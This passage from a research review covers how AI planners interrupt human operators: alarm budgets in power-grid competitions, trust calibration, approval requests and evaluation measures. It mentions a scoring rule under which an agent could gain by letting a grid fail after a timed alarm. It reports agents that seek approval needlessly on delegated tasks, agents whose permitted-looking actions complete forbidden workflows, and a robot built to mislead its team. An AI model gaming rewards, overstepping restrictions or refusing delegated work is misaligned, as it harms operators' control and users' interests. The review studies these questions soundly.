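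### What the best agents did

The competition attracted 100 participants. The organizers tested the agents on 24 simulated weeks, and the top two got these results:

| | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks without a blackout | 16 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Blackouts with a valid warning | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Average budget | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Time with less than 1 unit left | 1.5% | 10% |
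| Alarm score | 51.94 | 31.17 |
| Total score | 57.45 | 47.63 |

Almost two-thirds of the winner's lead over the runner-up came from the alarm score. Both agents sent alarms at about half the rate the budget could sustain on average, but the runner-up still ran short because it sent them close together.

The winner searched for sequences of up to four actions that would relieve an overload, and sent an alarm only if it found none. The runner-up chose the best immediate action from a list of actions that had worked before. Its alarms depended partly on fixed rules and partly on a model trained to detect when an alarm was appropriate. It often reacted as soon as an overload appeared.

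In one January week, the runner-up used up its attention budget on the third day. Its last alarm came 75 minutes before a blackout, too early to count, and it couldn't send another. The winner got through the same evening with four actions and didn't have a blackout until 95 minutes before the end of the week. It had enough budget left to warn of that blackout 20 minutes ahead.

In two of the weeks, the agents' last alarms came at nearly the ideal time, but Marot and colleagues think this was partly luck, because the agents had run out of budget and would probably have sent another alarm otherwise. Judging by the scores, eight of the nine valid warnings also named the wrong area, which is no better than guessing among the three areas.

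In six of the seven blackouts without a valid warning, the agent sent an alarm only ten minutes before the blackout, just too late to count. These late alarms often came right after the loss of a major line. To warn earlier, the agent would have had to recognize beforehand that it couldn't cope with losing that line.

The budget also did little to make alarms accurate. At 0.63 alarms a day, the winner sent about 83 in total. If each of its five valid warnings was a single alarm, only about 6% of its alarms came within the scoring window before a blackout. The runner-up's figure is about 4%. Even counting alarms that came just too early or too late to score, about nine in ten of each agent's alarms had no blackout soon after them. Some of those may have been raised for real problems that the agent then fixed.

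Under the scoring rules, a perfectly timed and located warning of a blackout earned as many alarm points as avoiding the blackout, so an agent might have gained by sending an alarm and then letting the grid fail at the right time. Marot and colleagues looked for this behavior in the failed weeks and found no sign of it.

### Simple alarm rules and capable agents

Marot and colleagues then tested how well a simple alarm rule could work. Their first rule sent an alarm if one line was out of service and another was overloaded. They combined it with two agents, one that never acted and one that simulated many possible actions and chose the best. They ran both on 24 simulated months, and every run ended in a blackout.

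Their second rule added a forecast. It simulated the loss of each line the opponent could disconnect, and sent an alarm if this would cause a large enough overload, provided there had been no recent alarm.

| | Agent that does nothing | Agent that acts |
|---|---|---|
| Blackouts with a valid warning, first rule | 14 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| Blackouts with a valid warning, second rule | 21 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

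If nobody acts, an overload on a weakened grid usually leads to a blackout, so a rule that detects overloads also predicts blackouts quite well. A capable agent fixes many overloads, but the rules did not separate these from the ones it could not fix. They therefore raised needless alarms and left too little of the attention budget for the necessary ones.

The capable agent's blackouts were probably also harder to predict. It had already dealt with the easy problems, so those that remained had more complicated causes or followed suddenly from the loss of a line. This suggests that a designer who improves the planner has to change the alarm rule too. Each improvement removes some of the failures the rule was good at detecting, and the rule has to account for what the planner can now fix. The winner did this to some extent by searching for a remedy before each alarm.

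### What the budget leaves out

No human operator took part in the competition. A valid alarm earned points, but nobody responded to it, and the blackout happened anyway. The results therefore show how well the agents predicted their own failures, but not whether an operator with 35 minutes' notice could have prevented any of them. Marot and colleagues say that future competitions may adjust the amount of notice.

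The organizers also chose the budget's numbers without measuring anyone's attention. Every alarm uses 1 unit, whether it is true or false and whether the operator is idle or handling an emergency. Marot and colleagues write that relevant alarms should strengthen the relationship between operator and agent and irrelevant ones should weaken it, but their rule deducts the same amount for both. The budget takes 16 hours to recover from an alarm, which is longer than most shifts, so the next alarm may go to a different person. In the experiments on interrupted tasks, people resumed their work within seconds. The budget makes more sense as a limit on how many alarms control room staff will tolerate than as a model of one person's attention.

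The organizers also made assumptions about trust. They borrowed a formula from a business book, *The Trusted Advisor*, in which trust depends on credibility, reliability and intimacy. According to Marot's slides, the competition represented credibility by naming the time and place of trouble, reliability by good operation and good warnings, and intimacy by the attention budget. Marot and colleagues concluded by these standards that even the two best agents were not yet trustworthy enough, without asking any operators.

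A strict budget would be dangerous in a real control room, because it could block a blackout warning if the planner had sent several alarms the day before. It is more useful in training, where it encourages the planner to be selective. Once deployed, the planner could then send every alarm it rated as serious enough.

### From a budget to a penalty

The 2023 competition used a larger grid, with 118 substations, and replaced the budget with a penalty for needless alerts. Artelys' *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024) explains that agents had to raise an alert when they expected to be unable to handle the loss of a line within the next hour. This rule addresses the main cause of the late alarms in 2021, because the agent has to judge its weaknesses before the line fails.

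RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward* gives the default points for training an agent. The software awards them after a line fails, according to whether the agent had raised an alert for that line beforehand:

| | Blackout within an hour | No blackout within an hour |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 2 | −1 |
| **No alert** | −10 | 1 |

If *p* is the probability that losing the line would cause a blackout, an alert earns 2*p* − (1 − *p*) points on average, and silence earns (1 − *p*) − 10*p*. The alert is better when *p* is above 1/7, or about 14%. This is the same calculation that Horvitz used for LookOut, and the threshold no longer depends on how many alerts the agent has already sent. (The competition calculated its official alert score separately, so the threshold there may have been different.)

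However, the training reward counts an alert only if the line fails. An agent could keep raising alerts all week for a line that never fails without losing any points, although an operator would have to look at them. By contrast, every alarm used up part of the 2021 budget. Grid2Op, the simulator used in the competitions, still has a reward for that older scheme, but the reward works only if the attention budget is switched on.

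Alerts decided the top place in 2023. The official score gave 60% of the weight to operation, 25% to alerts and 15% to the use of renewable energy, according to RTE (2023). Artelys, a consulting and software company, reports these scores for its own agent and the next two:

| | Total | Operation | Renewables | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artelys | 64.96 | 61.52 | 85.1 | 61.13 |
| Second place | 64.11 | 61.93 | 98.1 | 48.97 |
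| Third place | 60.82 | 59.44 | 90.14 | 46.55 |

The second agent ran the grid slightly better and used renewable energy much better, but it lost about 3 points of the total score for its weaker alerts, more than enough to put it behind. So a competition can reward agents for alerts that accurately signal their limits. However, this competition had no human operator, and Artelys considers the design of the interface with operators probably the most important remaining problem.

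### AI assistants in real control rooms

The best evidence from real grid operators concerns GridOptions, a tool that doesn't send alarms. It helps operators at the Dutch company TenneT prevent overloads over the next 24 hours, offering several options with the evidence for and against each. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) call it the first AI-based decision-support tool in a grid company's control room in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*. Operators open the tool when planning the next day, so it doesn't have to determine whether an interruption is worthwhile.

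In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) studied all eight senior operators who used the tool. Each worked through 11 small tasks in the control room. Four completed every task without help, and the other four finished with some assistance. On scales from 0 to 100, the eight operators averaged 69 for trust in AI tools, and three of them rated the tool's workload at 0 and its usability at about 92.

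The workload rating is hard to generalize. Viebahn and colleagues chose two of the three operators because they had done especially well on the earlier tasks, and the test didn't include a stressful situation or a poor suggestion from the tool. The researchers note that either of these might have changed the results. The study suggests that operators can use a planner comfortably if they choose when to use it, but it doesn't show how many unrequested alarms they would tolerate.

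In a real control room, much of the demand on operators' attention comes from sources other than the agent's alarms. Koster (2025), in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, describes operators at TenneT who have to piece together information from many separate systems, under growing pressure and mental load. The competition's budget falls only when the agent sends an alarm, so it would stay full even while an operator struggled to keep up with other systems.

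In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), an experiment with a simulated industrial plant, participants with an AI assistant had fewer alarms and opened fewer displays than those without one. But when a reactor problem set off a flood of alarms, they found it difficult to follow the assistant's recommendations precisely and recover the plant. This suggests that an attention budget for such a plant would have to fall with every alarm, including those that didn't come from the assistant.

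Evidence from air traffic control gives some support to the idea that an imperfect planner can be useful if people know when it is likely to fail. *Trustworthy AI* (2025) found that British controllers work safely with tools that are not completely dependable because they can recognize the situations where each tool goes wrong and know how to work around them. This fits the competition's aim of making an agent's limits visible.

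However, air traffic controllers don't depend on a tool's own warnings to know its limits. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) reports that they learn about unusual cases from experience and colleagues, compare the outputs of different tools, and follow their training never to rely on tools alone. An agent's alarms would be one more source to check. Such checking is a useful safeguard, since the best agents in 2021 gave no valid warning of three or four of their eight blackouts, but each check also takes attention that the budget doesn't include.

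In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) had expert instructors assess AI agents on a simulator course that regulators have certified for training controllers. This tests whether an agent can direct aircraft, but not whether it asks for help at the right time. In German rail, *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (2025) describes an assistant that suggests a solution for every foreseeable conflict between trains. The assistant has no limit on the number of suggestions, but it is meant to save attention by replacing many of the telephone calls between dispatchers and the staff who set the signals.

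The most direct successor to the 2021 competition is AI4REALNET, a European project on power grids, railways and air traffic that runs until March 2027. Bessa (2026), in *AINETUS*, lists alarm functions among the project's software for grid operators, including one that predicts when an AI agent will fail. AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* plans two rounds of validation. The project's report for the year to September 2025, on CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* page, describes 62 performance measures and methods for assessing operators' workload and trust, but gives no results from operators. There is therefore still no direct test with operators of the attention budget's central assumptions, that each alarm uses up a fixed amount of attention and that silence restores it at a steady rate.

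## How do interruptions change trust in the planner?

The grid competition relied on assumptions about how alarms affect trust, but researchers who work with real operators have to measure the effect. They can ask operators how much they trust a planner or observe how they use it, and the two methods can produce different results.

### Trust as people report it and as they act on it

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. An attitude influences behavior without determining it. An operator may trust the planner's new schedule but have no time to open the comparison. Another may distrust it and accept it anyway because checking would take too long. One participant in an experiment by Clare wrote that "If there was a lot happening it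 was easier to just trust" the planner. That operator's acceptances reveal more about workload than about trust. (Lee and See use "reliance" for any dependence on automation, which is broader than Meyer's sense.)

Lee and See give real examples of too much trust in automation and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

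Besides calibration, Lee and See distinguish two ways trust can fit a system well or badly. *Resolution* is how much a person's trust changes when the system's capability changes. *Specificity* is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. If an operator of the four vehicles trusted the planner equally in searching and tracking, that trust might match the planner's average capability but be wrong for each task, and a single rating of overall trust would not reveal this.

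### How trust feeds back on itself

Each interruption gives the operator some evidence about the planner. The operator's trust then affects whether they open the next schedule comparison and how carefully they read it. The outcome of that review changes their trust again.

Clare's computer model of the four-vehicle mission contains a similar loop, with five steps:

1. The operator compares how fast the vehicles are searching the map with how fast they expected them to.
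2. A larger shortfall lowers the operator's estimate of the planner's capability.
3. Trust moves toward that estimate, but with a delay.
4. An operator with less trust intervenes more often, by creating search tasks and requesting new schedules.
5. The interventions change how fast the vehicles search, and the comparison starts again.

The delay in the third step follows a simple rule:

change in trust per minute = (estimated capability − trust) / adjustment time

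Suppose trust starts at 80%, the operator's estimate of the planner's capability stays at 50%, and the adjustment time is five minutes. Trust then falls to 61% after five minutes and 54% after ten. An operator who starts with too much trust could therefore spend most of a ten-minute mission intervening too little, even if they recognize the planner's weaknesses from the beginning.

The loop normally corrects itself, because disappointing results lead the operator to intervene more, which improves the results. But in the model, interventions stop helping once the operator is overloaded. Results then get worse, trust falls further, and the operator intervenes even more. The vehicles in the model therefore search the most when initial trust is moderate, at 25% to 50% on its scale. Clare notes that these percentages have no practical meaning on their own. The matching rate of intervention, 3.5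 to 5.5 search tasks every two minutes, is easier to apply.

Clare fitted the model to an earlier experiment. Operators created 4.4 search tasks every two minutes in the missions that covered the most ground, and 2.4 in those that covered the least. He estimated that the first group made the vehicles search about two-thirds faster than the planner would have alone, and that the second slowed the search by about a sixth. However, he chose these groups by their results, so differences in skill may explain both the interventions and the coverage. The experiment had no direct measure of trust, so Clare used operators' satisfaction with the planner's schedules.

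The model leaves out the interruptions themselves. It treats trust as depending only on how the search is going, so a hundred needless alarms would have no direct effect on trust. It also assumes that operators can see how well the planner is doing, but they may discover many errors only by reviewing plans. Suppose 10 schedules in 100 contain a serious error. An operator who reviews them carefully might catch eight and conclude that the planner is wrong about 8% of the time, while one who skims might catch one and conclude that it is wrong about 1% of the time. Unless the missed errors come to light later, the lower estimate would make skimming seem justified.

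### Changing trust before a mission

If trust adjusts slowly, it may help to start operators at the right level of trust. Clare, Cummings and Repenning (2015), in *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, tried this by *priming* people, which means giving them information that shapes their expectations. They report that people who often play video games tended to overtrust the planner. Gamers primed for lower trust performed 10% better than gamers primed for higher trust.

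Clare's thesis gives fuller results, which make the benefit look much less certain. The participants were 48 students and researchers. After training, a third of them read six comments from earlier users praising the planner, a third read six complaints, and a third read nothing. Each then ran two 20-minute missions. Every two minutes, a window interrupted the operator to ask for a trust rating from 1 to 7.

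Reading praise for the automation raised people's trust ratings during the missions to 15% above those of people who had read nothing and 24% above those of people who had read complaints. Reading complaints did not measurably lower trust compared with reading nothing. Clare suggests that people will trust automation more because of what others report, but may have to work with it themselves before they trust it less. A questionnaire at the end found no difference in trust among the three groups.

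Across all 48 people, priming made no difference to how much of the map the vehicles searched (*p* = 0.98). The 10% improvement appeared only among the 18 who played video games at least once a week. Among these gamers, vehicles searched an average of 66.0% of the map for the five who had read complaints and 59.6% for the six who had read praise. This difference could be chance, even with each person's two missions counted separately (*p* = 0.086). Neither group differed reliably from the seven gamers who had read nothing. Clare also decided to examine gamers separately only after seeing other results, which makes a chance finding more likely.

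The gamers' behavior fits the loop. Those who had read complaints requested new schedules more often and created more search tasks, but were no busier overall. They also appeared to spend less time on each schedule (*p* = 0.082), so lower trust may have led them to review plans more often but not more carefully.

Among the 30 people who rarely or never played, priming changed the trust they reported but had no detectable effect on their behavior or performance. A designer who measured only reported trust would have thought the priming had worked on them.

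The claim that gamers overtrusted the planner is also open to question. They started with higher trust than other participants, and their trust later fell to the same level. But how often people played games had almost no correlation (0.008) with how much of the map their vehicles searched. If gamers trusted the planner too much at first, this did not noticeably harm their results as a group.

Lower trust may also have led operators to destroy more targets by mistake. In 14 of the 96 missions, the operator destroyed a target that was friendly or that the rules did not yet allow them to attack. People who had read complaints ran 11 of those 14 missions. They made such a mistake in about a third of their missions, compared with about one in twenty for everyone else. They were also slower to answer chat questions at two points in the mission. Clare thinks they may have had less attention to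 spare and missed or misread the rules. Using complaints to make operators more skeptical might therefore cause more mistaken strikes without reliably improving their searching.

Clare also tried to change expectations during the mission. A graph showed how much of the map the vehicles had searched, next to a line representing earlier users. Half of the participants saw a high line, taken from the best earlier missions, and half saw a low one. The model predicted that the high line would make people less satisfied with the planner, which would lead them to intervene more and search 8% more of the map.

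People who saw the high line were 30% less confident in their own performance, but their trust and the area searched didn't change measurably. In written comments, 79% of them mentioned pressure or frustration, compared with 13% of those who saw the low line. Some blamed the planner, and one stopped using the graph. Telling operators that results are disappointing may not help if they can't see how to improve them.

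### Asking too much and asking too little

People also form expectations about when a system should consult them. Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, studied how trust changes when an AI agent violates those expectations. Thirty people, mostly students, read 14 scenarios about agents that offered help unprompted. In the scenarios about trust, an imaginary user had told the agent either to get approval before acting or to act without asking.

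In one scenario, a user taking a language class tells the agent to get confirmation before adding any review session to the calendar. The agent asks first on the second day, but on the fourth day it adds a session without asking. Both sessions are suitable, and the only difference is whether the agent followed the instruction.

Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 at three points in the simulated week. Trust fell by 1.86 points on average when an agent that had followed the instruction then broke it, but rose by only 1.27 when an agent went back to following it. In sequences where the agent followed the instruction, broke it and followed it again, trust began at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, even though participants rated the last action 4.71 out of 5 for appropriateness.

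Needless questions also reduced trust. A user had told one agent not to seek approval, and a participant wrote, "I stopped trusting it after it asked the user again twice". When an agent kept breaking the instruction, whether by asking needlessly or by failing to ask, trust kept falling, by an average of 0.44 points between ratings.

Oh and colleagues then had participants choose between two agents. The first followed the instruction but left something out, such as the translation of one phrase. The second did all the work correctly but broke the instruction. Participants chose the first agent in 68.3% of comparisons (41 of 60) when the user required approval, but in only 15.0% (9 of 60) when the user had delegated the task. Each participant saw two scenarios of each kind.

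| The user's instruction | Agent that followed it | Agent that broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Get approval first | Asked, with incomplete work: 68.3% | Acted, with complete work: 31.7% |
| Go ahead without asking | Acted, with incomplete work: 15.0% | Asked, with complete work: 85.0% |

Oh and colleagues conclude that people more readily tolerate an agent that does too little than one that does too much. In the table, most participants also chose the agent that asked, whatever the instruction. One reason may be that a proposal is easy to correct. A user can add a missing translation before approving a calendar entry, but an agent that acts without asking has already put the incomplete entry in the calendar. When both agents' work was equally good, participants chose the one that followed the instruction 88.3% of the time across the two kinds of scenario, so the 15.0% does not mean that people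 who delegate are indifferent to needless questions.

The participants read scenarios that told them what the user wanted; they did not use an agent themselves. They favored the agent that followed the instruction about as often when they would have wanted something else (90.6%) as when they agreed with it (85.7%). The results therefore show how people judge an agent that ignores a clear instruction. They are weaker evidence about a planner's alarms, which operators seldom request or forbid one by one. Reading about a needless question also takes much less effort than answering one during other work.

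Another part of the study shows why declining help is a poor measure of distrust. Participants would accept correct help in only 26.7% of cases when it competed with the user's current work. They would accept help prepared overnight in 97.8% of cases, even if it needed correcting in the morning. They seem to have refused the correct help because it came at a bad time.

Agents do not yet match users' wishes well. Oh and colleagues also tested nine language models with simulated users. On tasks the user had delegated, the agents finished without a valid attempt to act 77% of the time. Claude Opus 5, which performed best overall, did so 46% of the time. Some of these cases may be ordinary failures rather than needless requests for approval. In the main tests, the models ran with reasoning switched off, and stronger models have since appeared.

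### Letting operators change the planner's objectives

An operator may lose trust in a planner that competently pursues the wrong goal. In Clare's priming experiment, 35% of participants wanted to assign vehicles themselves because they disagreed with the planner's choices. Some of those choices may have been sound, since the planner accounted for factors such as fuel that operators could overlook. But operators who can't see the reason for a choice may consider it a mistake.

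Clare and colleagues had earlier tested a way to narrow this gap. They let operators change the planner's objective function during a four-vehicle mission, by choosing either a single criterion or any combination of equally weighted ones. Operators rated their confidence and performance highest when they could combine criteria. They were also more aware of the situation, had more attention to spare, and changed the objective function less often. Mission performance did not differ significantly.

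Higher confidence without better results could indicate overtrust, but the improvement in awareness suggests that operators also understood more of what was happening. One participant in Clare's later experiment wrote that trust rose when the planner "visibly showed how assignments changed according to plan priorities". Seeing how changing priorities alters a schedule gives an operator some evidence about how the planner works, unlike a general assurance that it is reliable.

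In Forest's small experiment with drone schedules, participants preferred the interface that gave them the most control and trusted its plans more, according to Clare and colleagues. But the best plans by the instructions' criteria came from an interface without adjustable objectives. Control can therefore raise trust without producing better plans by those criteria.

Letting operators adjust the planner's objectives could also make replan prompts more useful. When the planner reports a schedule that is 10% better, that figure would reflect the priorities the operator had chosen.

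### Predicting whether a person will comply

A planner can also adapt to the operator's trust. Natarajan, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation*, built a robot that, before intervening, estimates whether a person will comply. In their computer game, a player steers the robot across a frozen lake with hidden slippery patches. The robot can carry out the player's move, block it, or replace it with another. It can also explain why it intervened, and the player can then accept or oppose its decision.

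The robot begins with little idea of how compliant the player is and updates its estimate after each response. In a simplified version, it starts as if it had already seen one acceptance and one refusal:

estimated chance of compliance = (acceptances + 1) / (interventions + 2)

If the player accepts one of the first four interventions, the robot estimates a 2/6, or 33%, chance that the player will accept the next one. The player loses 10 points for falling into a hole, so a warning that would certainly prevent a fall if heeded is worth only about 3.3 points on average. The robot uses its current estimate to simulate many possible continuations of the game, then chooses the action with the best expected score.

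In a first experiment with 29 people, Natarajan and colleagues compared fixed styles of intervention. Teams scored highest when the robot took control, but most players liked that style least when it came without an explanation. Most preferred a robot that blocked their move and explained why. Explanations made the robot more popular but did not significantly improve scores.

In a second experiment with 25 people, the adaptive robot scored higher than one that followed fixed rules, and players trusted it more. Seventeen ranked the adaptive robot first, and five ranked the fixed one first. A third robot used the adaptive robot's technique to make the team lose, and it succeeded, with an average score below zero. A planner that predicts compliance well can therefore help or harm, depending on its objective.

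The method also treats trust and the tendency to comply as the same thing, although refusing can be the right decision. In clear conditions, players identified slippery squares with 90% accuracy and the robot with 75%. In fog, the players' accuracy fell to 40% while the robot's stayed the same. A player with calibrated trust would usually follow the robot's warnings in fog and rely on their own view in clear conditions. A robot that kept only one estimate of compliance would judge this sensible player moderately stubborn in both. Players had just two rounds with each robot, too few to show how trust would develop over weeks of good and bad interventions.

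### Honest doubt or incompetence?

An operator can take a request for help as a sign that the planner is honest about its uncertainty, or as a sign that it can't do its job. A calculation shows that both readings can be partly right. Suppose a planner gets 90 of 100 plans right, and asks for a check on eight of the ten wrong plans and nine of the right ones:

| | Right plans | Wrong plans | Share that are right |
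|---|---|---|---|
| **The planner asks for a check** | 9 | 8 | 53% |
| **The planner does not ask** | 81 | 2 | 98% |

When the planner makes a request about a plan, the operator's trust in that plan should fall from 90% to 53%, and their trust in plans without a request should rise to 98%. If the planner made requests at random, about 90% of plans would be right with or without a request, so the requests wouldn't help the operator judge which plans to trust. The operator can tell a selective planner from a random one only by finding out whether the plans it flagged were wrong.

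The evidence on which reading people adopt is only indirect, because none of the experiments above compared a planner that admitted doubt with an equally accurate one that did not. In Oh and colleagues' scenarios, participants approved of a question when the user had required sign-off, but lost trust over a similar question when the user had delegated the task. Asking a question can therefore make a planner look considerate or incompetent, depending on what the user asked for.

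The cry-wolf effect supports the less favorable reading, at least when most warnings prove false. The players in Natarajan and colleagues' study preferred interruptions that came with explanations, but giving a reason for blocking a move is different from admitting that the robot may be wrong.

A planner could make the favorable reading easier by stating which information is uncertain. The message "This boat may be friendly" gives the operator a reason to doubt one label, while a request to confirm without an explanation may make the operator doubt the whole schedule. The planner could also report later whether the boat was friendly, so that the operator learns how reliable its warnings are.

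Higher trust ratings are a poor goal for such a design. If operators saw every request as a sign of weakness in the planner, a designer could raise the ratings by removing the requests. In the example, the operator would then get no warning about any of the ten wrong plans.

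## How should such systems be evaluated?

Designers can raise trust ratings by removing useful requests, so they need other ways to tell whether the system works. The other common measures also have gaps and can give conflicting results.

### Measures that disagree

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers decide whether an AI agent could take actions such as emailing a file. Half the requests broke a restriction the user had set, often in a way that only the earlier steps revealed. In one example, the user has told the agent to send only totals, and the agent asks to send a spreadsheet to an approved auditor. The request looks harmless, but the agent has filled the spreadsheet with raw invoice data.

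Each group of 20 people saw a different kind of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | Workload rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds | 27.3 |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds | 31.6 |
| The details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds | 44.3 |
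| The same facts, with their combined effect spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds | 43.0 |

The workload ratings come from NASA-TLX, a questionnaire in which people rate the mental, physical and time demands of a task, their effort, their frustration and how well they think they did. A designer who looked only at speed or workload would choose the short description, which let through more than half of the unsafe requests. It was easy to use because it gave people so little to check. (The difference in unsafe approvals between the last two prompts could be chance.)

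Performance can also drop without a clear rise in workload ratings. In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues, 2023), 28 people searched for tornado survivors with simulated drones. They found 91% of the survivors with four drones, but 83% with eight drones and about twice the area to search. Their workload ratings rose only from 51 to 57, which could be due to chance (*p* = 0.057).

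Task performance is the most direct measure, but the result depends on which outcome researchers count. The share of survivors who received supplies did not differ reliably between the two conditions, so researchers who measured only deliveries would have found no problem. Performance scores also do not show what caused a difference. People may have found fewer survivors because they were overloaded, or because the same number of survivors were spread over a larger area.

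Utilization does not measure the attention an operator pays without acting. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people an AI coding agent that sometimes produced code with a hidden defect, such as a billing function that ignored refunds. Participants were not typing for 62% of the time on tasks where they fixed the defect, compared with 43% on tasks where they did not. They may have been reading or thinking during those pauses. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish the two kinds of task.

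Researchers can use *situation-awareness probes* to find out what an operator knows. They might freeze a simulated mission, hide the map and ask where each vehicle is and what it will do next. The answers can reveal, before anything goes wrong, that an operator has lost track of events. But each probe is also an interruption, and it may teach the operator what to watch. Probes also don't measure the quality of decisions, since an operator who knows where every vehicle is can still choose a bad plan.

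Asking people to rate their trust during a mission also interrupts them. Hartzler and colleagues asked for a rating from 1 to 5 about every 30 seconds, and participants often ignored the request until a researcher reminded them. Asking only at the end avoids the interruption but misses changes during the mission. In their study, participants who reported more trust were more likely to accept recommendations without reading them, but the ratings had no meaningful correlation with performance. An average rating also cannot show whether trust is calibrated. To test that, researchers have to vary the planner's reliability, as Hartzler and colleagues did every three minutes, and check whether trust changes with it.

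Compliance is easy to count, but high compliance is good only if the alerts are right. Reliance is harder to observe because it concerns what people do when there is no alert. Researchers can record how often operators check the map unprompted, or include a fault that the planner misses and see whether the operators notice.

A stricter threshold raises the share of alerts that are true, so an evaluation should also report how many faults the planner missed.

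### Why approval speed and override rate mislead

A quick approval may mean that the operator did not read the prompt, or that the prompt was easy to understand. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the short description was the fastest prompt and the least safe. But people took about five seconds less with the prompt that spelled out the combined effect than with the log, and they did not approve more unsafe requests. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that a new display helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, with no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

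Slow reviews are not necessarily good. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. They probably spent some of the extra time fixing the defect, so requiring everyone to wait longer might not have helped.

Most participants checked the code, but often not in a way that could expose the defect. Of 71 attempts at tasks with a hidden defect, 65 included a check beyond the compulsory one. In 35, people produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, and in 30 they recognized it from that evidence. They fixed the defect in 28 attempts. In 79% of the failed attempts, people rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Many failed reviews would therefore have looked thorough in a record of clicks, tests and confidence ratings.

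The override rate has a different flaw, because it does not show which plans operators rejected. Suppose 10 of 100 plans are faulty. One operator rejects exactly those ten, while another rejects ten at random and catches one faulty plan on average. Both have an override rate of 10%. Clinical override rates are hard to interpret for the same reason. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) also cautions that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight.

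People may also approve a decision for reasons unrelated to the decision itself. EDPS (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes Polish employment offices where advisers could override software that sorted job seekers into categories. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt program, many employees processed automated debt notices without proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume. Low override rates in such places would be weak evidence that the software was right.

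A better test compares people's decisions with the correct ones and counts both the unsafe actions they approve and the legitimate ones they refuse. Hossain and colleagues reported approvals of unsafe actions alongside approvals of legitimate ones, because people can avoid every unsafe action by refusing everything. For the same reason, Yan reported the share of necessary actions that went ahead.

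### What each kind of study can answer

The choice of study matters as much as the choice of measure:

| Design | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator experiment | Do the operator and planner do better together in a mission that responds to their decisions? | Whether the benefit lasts in months of real work |
| Replay of recorded interactions | Would the planner have alerted at moments when people wanted it to? | Whether the alert would have improved the outcome |
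| Simulated operator | Which assumptions about people affect the result most? | Whether real people behave that way |
| Controlled user study | Does one change, such as a new prompt, alter people's decisions? | What happens when people have other work to do |
| Staged field trial | Does the system help in ordinary use? | Often why it helps, and how people handle rare failures |

Simulated operators are inexpensive and can complete thousands of missions, but the results depend on what researchers assume about how operators behave. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates staff who review possible errors in a US food-assistance program. Reviewing only the cases that the AI flags brings 17 jurisdictions to the target if staff correct 60% of the real errors among them, and 21 if they correct all of them. The simulation shows how much the reviewers' success matters,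 but finding out which percentage is more realistic requires studying real reviewers. The grid competition, which simulated operators' attention, had the same limitation.

An AI model can also stand in for the operator. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer was told how common errors were, then checked drafts for them. It checked more as the stated error rate rose, though not in the pattern the theory predicted. According to the paper, the test provides no direct evidence about people.

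Controlled studies with people are stronger evidence, but they often simplify the job. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most such studies use artificial tasks and indirect measures, which leaves a gap between research and practice. A participant asked to review twelve requests in twenty minutes may review them more carefully than an employee would on an ordinary afternoon. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that only approval logs from the workplace can distinguish real review from reflexive approval.

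A field trial can begin with the planner running silently and recording when it would have alerted the operator. Researchers then compare those moments with what happened. Next, a few operators receive the alerts while others do not. If that goes well, the planner can randomly send or withhold each low-risk alert, so that researchers can compare similar moments with and without one.

*Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (2026) describes a trial that randomized toothbrushing reminders in this way. The system sent reminders at times users had chosen in advance. Users brushed in only 1,808 of the 3,319 periods with a reminder, and when they brushed after a reminder, they did so 2.2 hours later on average. A laboratory test could easily have missed this mismatch between people's chosen times and their habits.

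If researchers randomize whether each prompt appears, one needless prompt may affect how an operator responds to the next, which makes the comparison less reliable. It would also be wrong to withhold a warning of serious danger for an experiment. Researchers can instead introduce the new system to whole teams in a random order, as the trial in Dutch intensive care units did.

### Replay testing with group chats

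A transcript records what people said, but not when they would have welcomed information that nobody gave them. *When Should AI Chime In?* therefore asked the people in the conversations. Groups of two to four chatted by text for 15 to 25 minutes about a research question or an imaginary trip or event, then wrote factual messages that an assistant could have contributed. For a trip to Boston, for example, one message gave the length of the train journey to New York.

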